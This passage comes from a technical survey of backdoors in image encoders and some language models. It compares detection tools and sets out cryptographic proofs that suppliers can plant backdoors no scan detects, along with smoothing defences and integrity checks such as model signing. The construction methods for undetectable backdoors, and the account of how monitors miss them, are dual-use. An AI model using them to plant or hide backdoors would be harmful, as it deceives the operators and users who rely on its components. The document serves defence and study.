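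The perfect score for language models came from a contest that included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later tested the best scanners from four teams, all with perfect scores, on 12 language models with less reliable backdoors. Results varied widely, and the worst scanner did about as well as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had reduced the typical score by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker who can try many times might accept a backdoor that works only sometimes.

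The scanners also had trouble with untampered models. Some had accidental backdoors, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. Huang and colleagues found one in an OpenCLIP model. Ex-Ray, a tool from the Purdue-led team, compares a reconstructed trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes and dismisses the trigger if they largely match. Adding Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%. But an attacker can exploit a natural trojan too, so dismissing one doesn't show that the model is safe.

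Many scanners were overfitted to the details of a particular contest. They performed fairly well on a new architecture or dataset, but were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which an operator who downloads an encoder rarely knows. Combining scanners from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, though the gain was less consistent on new data.

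Reese and colleagues call today's largest language models an unsolved security problem, despite BAIT's perfect score. The programme did not cover models much larger than seven billion weights, and its work on subtler language-model backdoors had only begun.

### The newest detectors

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) gives the most informative recent comparison for image encoders. It retests several detectors on seven attacks, using 224-by-224-pixel images, the size that the traffic-sign firm uses.

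Their own detector, DEFUSE, extends the idea behind DeDe. It adapts a large image generator to draw a picture from an embedding, then uses a trusted encoder to compare the drawing with the original. A drawing of a stop sign from another angle differs from the photograph in nearly every pixel but still shows a stop sign, so comparing meaning works better than comparing pixels. If *G* is the generator and *φ* the trusted encoder, the score is

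*s*(*x*) = cos(*φ*(*x*), *φ*(*G*(*e*(*x*)))),

and a low score suggests a backdoor. Like DeDe, DEFUSE needs the original picture and black-box access to the suspect encoder.

The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector finds more of the triggered pictures and flags fewer ordinary ones. Guessing would score about 0.5 in this test. Huang and colleagues used the outlier method to clean CLIP's training data.

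| Detector | BadEncoder | Worst of seven attacks | Best of seven attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Outlier method | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| DeDe | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| DEFUSE | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

DECREE's low score is partly unfair, because its designers meant it to judge whole encoders and this test used it to judge pictures. DeDe's low score is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the larger pictures and state that the original tests used 64 by 64 pixels. But Hou and colleagues report using 32 by 32 for some attacks and 224 by 224 for the two on CLIP. DeDe was perfect on one of those two, yet scored 0.59 on the same kind of attack in the retest. Differences in the encoders or in DeDe's settings probably account for some of the drop. *The Platonic Defense* also reports poor results for DeDe, but it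 has the same lead author as the retest and both papers promote rival methods, so a retest by another group would be more convincing.

DEFUSE clearly did best, but it would still overwhelm an operator with false alarms. On BadEncoder, it caught 93.4% of the triggered pictures, and 84.3% of its alarms were correct. If half the test pictures carried a trigger, as the scores imply, it wrongly flagged about 17% of the ordinary ones. Across the seven attacks, the same calculation gives false-alarm rates between 8% and 23%. If only ten pictures in a million carried a trigger, DEFUSE would raise at least 80,000 false alarms.

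Chen and colleagues also tried a less extreme mixture, in which 1% of the pictures were triggered and each detector could discard at most 10% of them. Only DEFUSE and the outlier method succeeded, and only against the attack that poisons CLIP's training data. They reduced that attack's success rate to 10% or less.

They also used the generator as a purifier, replacing each suspicious picture with a redrawn one. Attack success fell from 95.2% to 8.0% for one attack on CLIP and from 88.9% to zero for another. But the system then labelled only 22% and 28% of the triggered pictures correctly. The generator and the trusted encoder are also upstream components, and the work on DIFF2 showed that a purifier can have a backdoor too.

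The firm can therefore do most to detect a compromised encoder before installing it. A DECREE scan is quick and would probably catch BadEncoder in its original form. Scanning the finished classifier as well would cover the firm's own labels, though less reliably. If neither test finds anything, the firm has ruled out the simpler attacks with fixed triggers, but not the newer ones that DECREE missed. The detectors that check individual pictures respond to more kinds of attack, but are better suited to re-examining a few doubtful requests than to screening all of them.

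## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Scanners that miss recent attacks may improve, and attackers may then find ways to evade the improved versions. But cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of model, a supplier can plant a backdoor that no practical detector will find, including any invented in the future. These results depend on exactly how detection is defined, and most of them concern models quite unlike the traffic-sign firm's encoder.

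### What "undetectable" means

Training uses random numbers, so an honest supplier who trains a model twice gets two slightly different models. Let *h* be a model from the honest procedure and *h̃* one from a dishonest procedure, which also gives the supplier a secret key for activating the backdoor. A detector examines a model and either raises an alarm or does not. Its advantage is

|Pr(alarm on *h̃*) − Pr(alarm on *h*)|,

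which is the gap between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. If a model is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, a detector with advantage *a* gives the right answer with probability at most ½ + *a*/2.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definitions of undetectable backdoors. In these definitions, a number *n*, the security parameter, sets how hard the secret is to break. The detector is limited to polynomial time, which means it can take at most some fixed power of *n* steps.

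- A backdoor is black-box undetectable if every polynomial-time detector that can only query the model has a negligible advantage. "Negligible" means that as *n* grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and every other such power.
- It is white-box undetectable if the same holds for detectors that receive a complete description of the model, including its weights.
- Computational undetectability covers any definition that limits the detector's running time, as both of these do.
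- Statistical undetectability removes the time limit. It requires the total variation distance between the distributions of *h* and *h̃* to be small, so even a detector with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage.

This is the distance *d* from the discussion of monitoring, measured here between models instead of embeddings. "Small" can be a weaker requirement than "negligible". In the main statistical result, the distance shrinks towards zero as the models grow, but too slowly to be negligible.

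An accuracy test is itself a detector, so a backdoor that meets any of these definitions must leave accuracy almost unchanged.

### A backdoor that no query can find

Goldwasser and colleagues' first theorem uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Someone with only the public key cannot forge a signature in any reasonable time, even after seeing many genuine ones.

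The theorem applies to any model. The backdoored version gives the same output as the original unless the input contains a valid signature, in which case the attacker decides the output. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two versions differ, so even billions of queries would not help. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption.

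This backdoor is not white-box undetectable, because someone who reads the model may well notice the part that checks signatures. They could use that part to recognise triggered inputs as they arrive, but could not produce one themselves. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any neural network into one of similar size, with one more layer, that gives identical outputs. Gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves the converted network unchanged. An operator who tried to adapt it to a new task would probably notice that training had no effect.

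### A backdoor that survives full inspection

Their second theorem covers a narrower class of models but a much stronger inspector. In the random Fourier features method, the model has the form

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)) ).

The lists *g*ᵢ contain random numbers from a normal distribution, and training adjusts only the weights *w*ᵢ. A dishonest supplier runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but draws the *g*ᵢ from a different distribution with a hidden pattern. The supplier can then use the pattern to reverse the model's label for any input by changing the input slightly. Nobody else can efficiently distinguish this model from one with normally distributed *g*ᵢ, even with all the weights and the training data.

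The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard to solve. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems involve finding short steps between its points. A similar theorem, for networks with one layer of random neurons, assumes instead that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data when the pattern affects only a few of the measurements.

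The random-features backdoor is easy to copy. The attacker adds the same secret to every input, so anyone who captures one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the secret. The backdoor may also give the attacker very little advantage, since Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that an outsider can efficiently make stronger misleading inputs for these models without knowing the secret.

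The theorem's more important implication is that a supplier could prove it ran the right program on the right data and still deliver a backdoored model, by tampering only with the random numbers the program uses. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could provide those numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly, which works as long as one server is honest. This helps a customer who buys only computing power, but it helps much less if the customer also relies on the supplier to design the model and the training.

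### When the first layer compresses at random

The work by Bogdanov and colleagues is the closest of these results to the subject of upstream components. Their models start with a layer that shrinks the input and never changes during training, so it is in effect a preprocessing step. They write the model as

*M*(*x*) = *g*(*Ax*),

where *A* is a table of random numbers with *m* rows and *n* columns. Multiplying by *A* turns *n* input numbers into *m* < *n* numbers. Engineers use such tables because they roughly preserve the distances between inputs, a fact known as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The function *g* stands for all the later layers.

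The theorem has three constraints:

1. The first layer is a compressing table of independent, normally distributed numbers, and it stays frozen.
2. The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. For some positive α and β, α‖*u* − *v*‖ ≤ ‖*g*(*u*) − *g*(*v*)‖ ≤ β‖*u* − *v*‖ for all *u* and *v*.
3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

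The last constraint is important. Any table that compresses turns some non-zero lists of numbers into exactly zero. Anyone can calculate these lists, but they usually contain fractions. It is much harder to find a list of small whole numbers that the table turns into something extremely close to zero.

The dishonest supplier makes *A* together with a secret list *z*, whose entries are all +1 or −1, so that *Az* is almost zero. For any input *x*,

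*A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* ≈ *Ax*.

The inputs *x* and *x* + *z* differ in every entry, and an honest table typically maps them to points about √(*mn*) apart. The backdoored table maps them to almost the same point, so every later model receives almost the same numbers for both. A monitor placed after this layer therefore has little to distinguish them by, like the firm that receives identical embeddings from two vans.

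The attacker has less freedom than with BadEncoder, which can give a stop sign the embedding of a speed-limit sign. Here the two inputs must differ by *z* or a small multiple of it. This would still suit an attacker who wants a system to overlook a change.

### What happens as compression rises

The first guarantee is that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, with all their weights visible, is at most of order √(*m*/*n*), up to logarithmic factors. It does not rely on the assumption that any computational problem is hard.

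The second concerns the strength of the backdoor. Strength compares how close an outsider can bring the outputs of two different inputs with how close the secret brings them:

strength = (smallest output distance an outsider can reach in polynomial time) / (largest output distance between *x* and *x* + *z*).

A value above 1 means that the secret gives its owner an ability nobody else has. If lattice problems are hard, the strength is at least of order

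2^(*n*/*m*) / (√(*nm*) × β/α),

leaving out one minor factor. The table shows the main term of each formula.

| Compression, *n*/*m* | √(*m*/*n*), which limits detection | 2^(*n*/*m*), which drives strength |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 65,536 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 256 | 0.0625 | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ |

More compression makes the backdoor both harder to detect and more powerful. Detection gets harder slowly, since quadrupling the compression only halves the limit, while the backdoor's strength grows exponentially. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps at most about 16 significant digits, so a real model could not reach the largest values.

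Unlimited computing power does not help the detector, because honest tables have the same weakness. There are 2^*n* possible lists of +1s and −1s, and with enough compression a typical honest table sends many of them close to zero. The number of such lists varies little from table to table, so ensuring that one particular list is among them barely changes the distribution of tables. A detector that could search every list would find such lists in honest models too, and the dishonest supplier's only advantage is knowing one of them.

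The limit on detection is nearly exact, because a simple test comes close to reaching it. The sum of the squares of all the numbers in the table averages *mn* for an honest table and about *mn* − *m* for a backdoored one. This sum varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √(2*mn*), so the difference is about √(*m*/(2*n*)) standard deviations. At a compression of 64 that is about 0.09, which is too small to be useful evidence about one model. An auditor who combined the results from about 500 tables that the same supplier had made separately would see a difference of about two standard deviations.

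### How far the theorem reaches

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration with Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 pictures of clothing. The first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier trained on the resulting embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so a model can meet the constraints and still be useful. But the compression was only about threefold, which makes √(*m*/*n*) 0.57, and the formula for strength gives a value well below 1. The demonstration shows that the idea can work in a trained model, but it doesn't show that the theorem protects the attacker at this size.

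They also tested tables that reduced 100 numbers to 10, 20 or 30. The secret list brought the result within about 0.0000000003 of zero, while the best of three algorithms without the secret got no closer than 0.03. The secret improved the result by a factor of 200 million or more, although 2^(*n*/*m*) is at most 1,024 for these tables. The researchers explain that such an extreme backdoor makes backdoored tables statistically distinguishable from honest ones, so the strongest guarantee does not apply here. They think it plausible that every efficient test would still fail, and a standard normality test showed nothing unusual, but they have no proof.

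Depth can also weaken the guarantee. A common setting for one type of neuron can shrink distances a hundredfold in each layer. With ten layers, the bound on strength could fall by a factor of 10²⁰, and the compression would have to rise by about 66 to compensate.

Typical image encoders do not meet the constraints, because they learn their first layer and compress again later. A classifier with ten labels also breaks the second constraint, since it must reduce its numbers to ten scores. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore state the result for models that produce embeddings. If an ordinary classifier were added to such a model, the proof that outsiders cannot find inputs with matching outputs would no longer apply, because matches might arise in the later layers. The classifier would still receive nearly identical numbers for *x* and *x* + *z*.

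### Results for other models

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, describe a backdoor for any neural network that its supplier obfuscates before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can make sense of its code, and an honest supplier might use it to protect trade secrets. The backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form of obfuscation, both exist. Known versions of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow for practical use.

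Two papers from May 2026 study the kinds of image classifier that people deploy. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove white-box undetectability for pretrained classifiers, assuming that sparse PCA is hard. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12. The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that normal training would not produce such a copy. Accuracy also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and an operator who knew the original's accuracy could detect the larger losses. The guarantee describes what happens as models grow, and it seems loose at real sizes.

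Eggen and colleagues show that detecting their own attack amounts to telling apart two unknown distributions of weights. They conjecture that this is infeasible but do not prove it.

| Work | Models covered | Kind of undetectability | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Black-box, computational | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with random weights | White-box, computational | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
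| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks that the supplier obfuscates | White-box, computational | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random compressing first layer, with two further constraints | White-box, statistical | None for undetectability, hard lattice problems for strength |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | White-box, computational | Sparse PCA is hard |
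| Eggen and colleagues | Image classifiers from an outside trainer | White-box, conjectured | Two unknown distributions are infeasible to tell apart |

These proofs show that no scan can exclude every attack on a model from an untrusted supplier, though a clean scan makes some attacks unlikely. They do not show that typical backdoors are undetectable. The attacks that DECREE detected left a clear mark in the embeddings, and the proofs give no method for hiding it.

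### The hardness assumptions at the end of 2026

Lattice problems also underlie new encryption standards. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026), the AI company Anthropic published four papers on 30 November 2026 with results that an internal model had found. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is a little slower than polynomial time.

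The algorithm works on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, reports no better attack on unstructured lattices and says that other findings in the papers strengthen their foundations. Even against the structured standards, the new attack needs far more computation than older ones. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) also concludes that lattice-based cryptography remains unbroken. The backdoor theorems rely on unstructured lattices, so the new algorithm does not undermine them.

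*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note written largely by ChatGPT, derives another attack from results in recent preprints. The attack would take less than exponential time but more than polynomial time, so it would not affect the theorems above, which require only that no polynomial-time attack exists.

A third development is less certain. Two days after Anthropic's papers, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum encryption faster. Anthropic and OpenAI then said the agency was referring to separate weaknesses their researchers had found. As of 5 December, no practical break of any encryption in use was publicly known.

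If lattice problems turned out to be easy, the random-features backdoor might become detectable. The backdoor in the compressing layer would stay statistically undetectable, because that part of the proof does not depend on lattices. But outsiders might then be able to find matching inputs themselves, in both honest and backdoored models.

### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

An operator may be able to stop a backdoor from working without knowing whether there is one. One method is randomised smoothing, discussed earlier with purifiers, but here the operator averages the model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input instead of taking the most common label. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if the noise typically moves an input by a distance σ, two inputs much closer together than σ get nearly the same averaged output, even if an attacker designed the model. A backdoor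 that depends on a very small change to the input then stops working. The average also stays close to the truth overall if the true answers vary smoothly, but it becomes less accurate as σ grows, so the operator has to guess how large the attacker's change will be. A sticker changes a few pixels a great deal, and the noise needed to mask it might also make ordinary signs unreadable.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out another weakness of smoothing, which is that it works only if the model is right about most inputs near the one in question. A malicious trainer can make the model wrong about a chosen input and everything close to it without noticeably reducing overall accuracy, and averaging those wrong answers gives another wrong answer. Smoothing also wouldn't help with the compressing layer, because *x* + noise and *x* + *z* + noise still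 produce almost the same numbers.

The 2024 paper proposes a different approach, which it compares to washing one's hands. Washing removes germs that nobody can see, and does no harm if there were none. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program *P* adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at some maximum, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, one can pick a random number *u* and compute

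(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*),

using *P* for all three operations. Each has a 15% chance of error, so the result is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The method never asks *P* for *x* + *y* directly, so it doesn't matter whether someone has tampered with that particular sum.

The operator of a machine-learning model replaces one suspicious input with several random ones, each of which looks ordinary on its own. A model that is accurate on ordinary inputs will answer most of these replacements correctly, and the operator combines the answers into a label for the original input. This requires only black-box access to the model and assumes only that it is accurate on ordinary inputs, which the operator can check.

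Cleaning a model this way requires a rule that connects the true answers for different inputs. The paper gives methods for answers that nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula. Another method produces a complete clean model for certain rules on yes-or-no features, such as shallow decision trees. The researchers also prove that no such method can work for every kind of data. A lender's risk score might come close to a simple formula, but nobody knows a simple formula that turns pixels into the names of road signs. The correct name may be nearly a linear function of a good embedding, but an operator who worked with embeddings would clean only the classifier and leave the encoder unchanged.

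### Catching the trigger as it arrives

Another possibility is to check each input at the moment of use. This can be easier than judging a model in the abstract, because a triggered input is itself a clue. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study it as a game for models with two labels:

1. The attacker chooses the distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from an agreed class.
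2. Chance picks one input *x*\* from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* at *x*\* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, each with probability ½, and must say which.

The defender can read the function's full description and see the input, which is far more information than a monitor has if it receives only embeddings.

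With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is the larger of ½ and

1 − (a constant) × *V*ε,

where *V* is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of labels. For linear classifiers on 512 numbers, *V* is 513. If the backdoor changes one input in 100,000, *V*ε is about 0.005, and the defender almost always wins. For a network with tens of millions of weights, *V* is probably in the millions or more, and the same backdoor would leave the defender with no guarantee better than guessing.

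The defender wins by relearning the function. It draws a small random sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the label of the input being checked. It repeats this with new samples and raises an alarm if the majority of predictions disagrees with the suspect function. A rare backdoor seldom affects a small sample, which helps the defender. But over the firm's million requests, an error rate of 0.5% would mean about 5,000 false alarms.

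Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with limited time has an efficient defence for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But if indistinguishability obfuscation and related cryptographic tools exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which can represent almost any practical program.

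The positive results also require the trigger to be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it before choosing *f*, the defender could not tell whether *f*\* was the original with a backdoor added or a backdoored function with its backdoor removed. In the opposite setting, studied in the 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker picks the input but not the data. Putting a sticker on a stop sign is closer to this second setting, because the attacker chooses the sticker but not the roads on which the vans drive. The known defences in that setting require the true answers to follow a simple rule.

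## Checking a component's origin and integrity

If no scan can rule out every backdoor, it makes sense to check where a component came from and whether anyone has altered it since. Operators can check both cryptographically, without running the component. The results are more certain than a scanner's, but they cover less than operators may assume.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short number called a digest, which is 256 bits long for SHA-256. Changing one weight in an encoder gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. The traffic-sign firm could record its encoder's digest when it finishes testing and from then on reject any file with a different one. This is called pinning, and it would keep the firm from unknowingly loading an update that the publisher released under the old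 name.

A firm cannot learn who made a file by pinning it. A digest posted beside the model doesn't help much either, because an intruder who can replace the model can usually replace the digest too. The publisher therefore needs to sign the digest with a private key that the intruder does not have.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has built tools for this. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the first full version in April 2025, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, described the format that June. Signing and checking a model works like this:

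1. The publisher's program computes a digest for every file in the model, including weights, settings and any tokeniser, and lists the digests in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
3. The firm downloads the model and the signature, and gets the publisher's public key or certificate from a source it trusts.
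4. The firm's program checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes every digest and compares the two lists.

A publisher who doesn't want to manage a long-lived signing key can use Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to an online account and records it in a public log.

The firm should finish step 4 before it opens the model, because some files run code as they load. *Modelstamp* (2026) describes a tool that follows this order and also reports changes in selected parts of the software environment. One option uses a secret key that the publisher and the user share. This option detects alterations by outsiders but cannot prove who published the model, since anyone with the key can produce a valid authentication code.

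According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* says that the company's model-serving software compares checksums automatically, but users have to check the signature separately.

### Checking again when the model loads

A file that was genuine at download may not be genuine a month later, and many systems download the model again each time they start. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) studies this problem on Kubernetes, which starts and stops copies of programs across many machines. Kubernetes usually makes its security decisions before a new copy fetches the model, so checking the model's address cannot establish which bytes will arrive. The paper proposes putting the check in the program that downloads the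 model, and measures the overhead this would add.

| Method | 14 GB model | 140 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash afterwards, as a separate step | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing a model during the download adds almost no time, because the processor can hash data faster than it arrives. Hashing a very large model afterwards means reading it all from disk again. The difference hardly matters for image encoders, most of which are smaller than 2 GB, because hashing a 2 GB model separately took only about two extra seconds. These figures exclude the signature check, which takes no longer for larger models.

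The check has to block the model whenever anything goes wrong, including when the signature is missing, because an intruder who can alter the model can also delete its signature. This also lets the intruder stop the service from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm. After the check, another program with access to the same storage could still change the file.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, narrow this gap by checking the model in the memory of the graphics processor that will run it. Ordinary hashing works through a file from start to finish, which wastes a processor built to do thousands of things at once. Sentry instead uses a Merkle tree. It cuts the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks in parallel, and then hashes the digests in pairs until one is left. With four blocks *b*₁ to *b*₄ and a hash function *h*, the final digest is

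*h*( *h*( *h*(*b*₁), *h*(*b*₂) ), *h*( *h*(*b*₃), *h*(*b*₄) ) ).

A change to any block changes every digest above it, including the last.

The largest model tested, the language model GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion weights and takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. Sentry's fastest version was 11 to 269 times faster than the ordinary method, depending on the model and the hash function. The gains were smallest with SHA-256, for which many ordinary processors have special instructions. Sentry needed 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, which takes up 8.6 GB, and signing took about nine milliseconds. An operator could reasonably run such a check at every start.

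Sentry can also produce a digest for each layer, though more slowly. Per-layer digests would suit the traffic-sign firm, which keeps its encoder fixed and trains only the last layer. The firm could use them to show an auditor that every other layer still matches what the publisher signed.

Gan and Ghodsi assume an attacker who can alter the model on its way to or from a hub, on the hub itself, or on the user's disk. They also assume that the machines that sign and verify are secure. An attacker who controls the firm's computer could skip the check. Sentry covers models and datasets, but not the programs around them. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the same gap in current methods generally, which verify the model but not the rest of the environment it runs in. A tampered resizing routine could therefore feed altered images to a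 genuine encoder.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who supplied a component and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but not that the maker was honest. Someone who builds a backdoored encoder with BadEncoder's method can sign it like any other file, and it will pass every check described so far. An encoder from an honest publisher who unknowingly trained it on poisoned web pictures will also pass.

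A signature's usefulness also depends on who signed the file. If the firm uses a smaller copy of a famous encoder, published by a developer it has never heard of, confirming that the file came from that developer offers little reassurance. The signature still identifies someone to hold responsible, and it stops a stranger from passing off a file as the work of a well-known laboratory.

Kliukovkin points out that an attacker who controls the storage can replace the current model with an older one from the same trusted publisher, perhaps one with a known flaw, and its signature will still be valid. The firm should therefore specify the model and version it expects as well as the signer.

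### Lists of ingredients

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a product contains. For ordinary software, it names the packages and their versions. A bill of materials for AI adds the base model, the training data, the licence and similar details. These lists are mainly useful after somebody finds a problem. For example, when researchers found an accidental backdoor in an OpenCLIP model, a company with complete lists could have searched them for that model and anything derived from it.

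Complete lists are rare, however. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automatic generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The lists scored 54 out of 100 for completeness on average, and none scored above 69. Basic fields such as the format version were always present, but the section on the model's data, limits and evaluation was only about 20% complete, and only 39% of the lists named a dataset. The generator can use only what publishers have written, so the low scores mostly reflect the publishers' documentation. The score also doesn't measure whether entries are true, so a dishonest publisher could raise it with false ones.

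In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 32% of model publishers and 20% of model users expected resistance to tools that generate these lists. Publishers mentioned the work of tracing every data source, and users worried that the tools would produce wrong entries. Only 22% of publishers said they fully document more than 80% of their models. The most common reason publishers gave for incomplete documentation was a lack of time.

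### Rebuilding the component

Reproducible builds offer stronger evidence than a list. Someone other than the publisher compiles the published source code and checks whether the result matches the released program byte for byte. A match shows that the program came from that source, unless both builds used the same compromised compiler. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that Debian, a large free operating system, has made more than 96% of its packages reproducible in continuous tests.

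Liu and Tsai looked for an equivalent for compressed models. Many people run a quantised copy of a model, in which someone other than the original maker has usually rounded the weights to fewer bits. The maker's signature does not cover this copy, and a signature from the person who quantised it does not show that it is a faithful version of the original. Repeating the quantisation and comparing the results would show whether it is.

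They examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in one common format, most of which held language models. None recorded everything a checker would need, although the original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 75% of them. All of them lacked a record of the software environment, which matters because compiler settings can change how a calculation rounds, as in the backdoors that compilation activates.

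In trials with four repositories, Liu and Tsai could rebuild only one of eight files exactly from the published details. They could rebuild seven on a common type of processor once they also matched the compiler setting and the publisher's choice of precision for each part of the model. Publishers could easily record both. Checkers should still require an exact match, because Liu and Tsai estimate that harmless differences could hide random tampering with about 0.2% of the weights, and their statistical test did not detect a small, deliberately placed change.

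Rebuilding a compressed copy of a model checks only the compression step. Training is much harder to check because, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain, nobody can repeat it and get the same weights bit for bit. A digest therefore cannot show that a model came from the training its publisher describes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) discusses proof-of-training methods, which let a developer show that a model went through a particular process. Even a perfect proof might not rule out the random-features backdoor, which changes only the random numbers used in training.

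### Proving which encoder ran

Attestation checks which component is in use. Some processors have a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read or change. When a program starts there, the processor hashes it and signs the digest with a key that the manufacturer built in. A remote party can then check the signature and compare the digest with the expected one. If the computers in its vans had such processors, the delivery company could prove to the traffic-sign firm that those computers run the agreed encoder, while keeping its photographs private.

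Erfan and colleagues list several research systems that apply this to models. One of them, AICert, produces hardware-backed evidence linking a model to its training settings and digests of its training data. Gan and Ghodsi note that NVIDIA's recent Hopper and Blackwell graphics processors support protected computation. In a 2024 benchmark of the Hopper generation, Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that this protection slowed typical language-model requests by a few per cent. The larger burden is probably that the operator has to buy suitable hardware and trust its manufacturer.

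A proof of correct computation does not require a trusted chip. The van's computer first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the encoder's weights without revealing them. With each embedding *v*, it sends a proof that *v* = *g*(*x*) for the committed encoder *g* and some photograph *x*. Anyone can check the proof quickly, but producing it takes far more computation than running the encoder. zkCNN, a system from 2021, needed about 88 seconds to prove one result from an image classifier with 15 million weights, and less than a tenth of a second to check the proof. Later systems are faster, but a vehicle approaching a stop sign has very little time, so proofs are more realistic for auditing a few past decisions.

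Both methods verify that the agreed encoder produced the embedding. If that encoder has a backdoor, its embeddings will still pass.

### Safeguards inside the pipeline

Since no certificate proves that the maker is honest, the firm may not want to depend on a single maker. It could run two encoders from different organisations, train a classifier on each, and act only when the labels agree. An attacker would then need one trigger that works on both.

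Comparing two classifiers takes roughly twice the computing of running one. If each is 97% accurate, they can disagree on as many as 6% of ordinary requests, or 60,000 in a million, which is too many to investigate in order to find ten attacks. Instead of having the firm investigate them, the car can treat each disagreement as an unreadable sign and leave the decision to the driver. This makes the comparison more useful as a safety measure than as a way to detect attacks.

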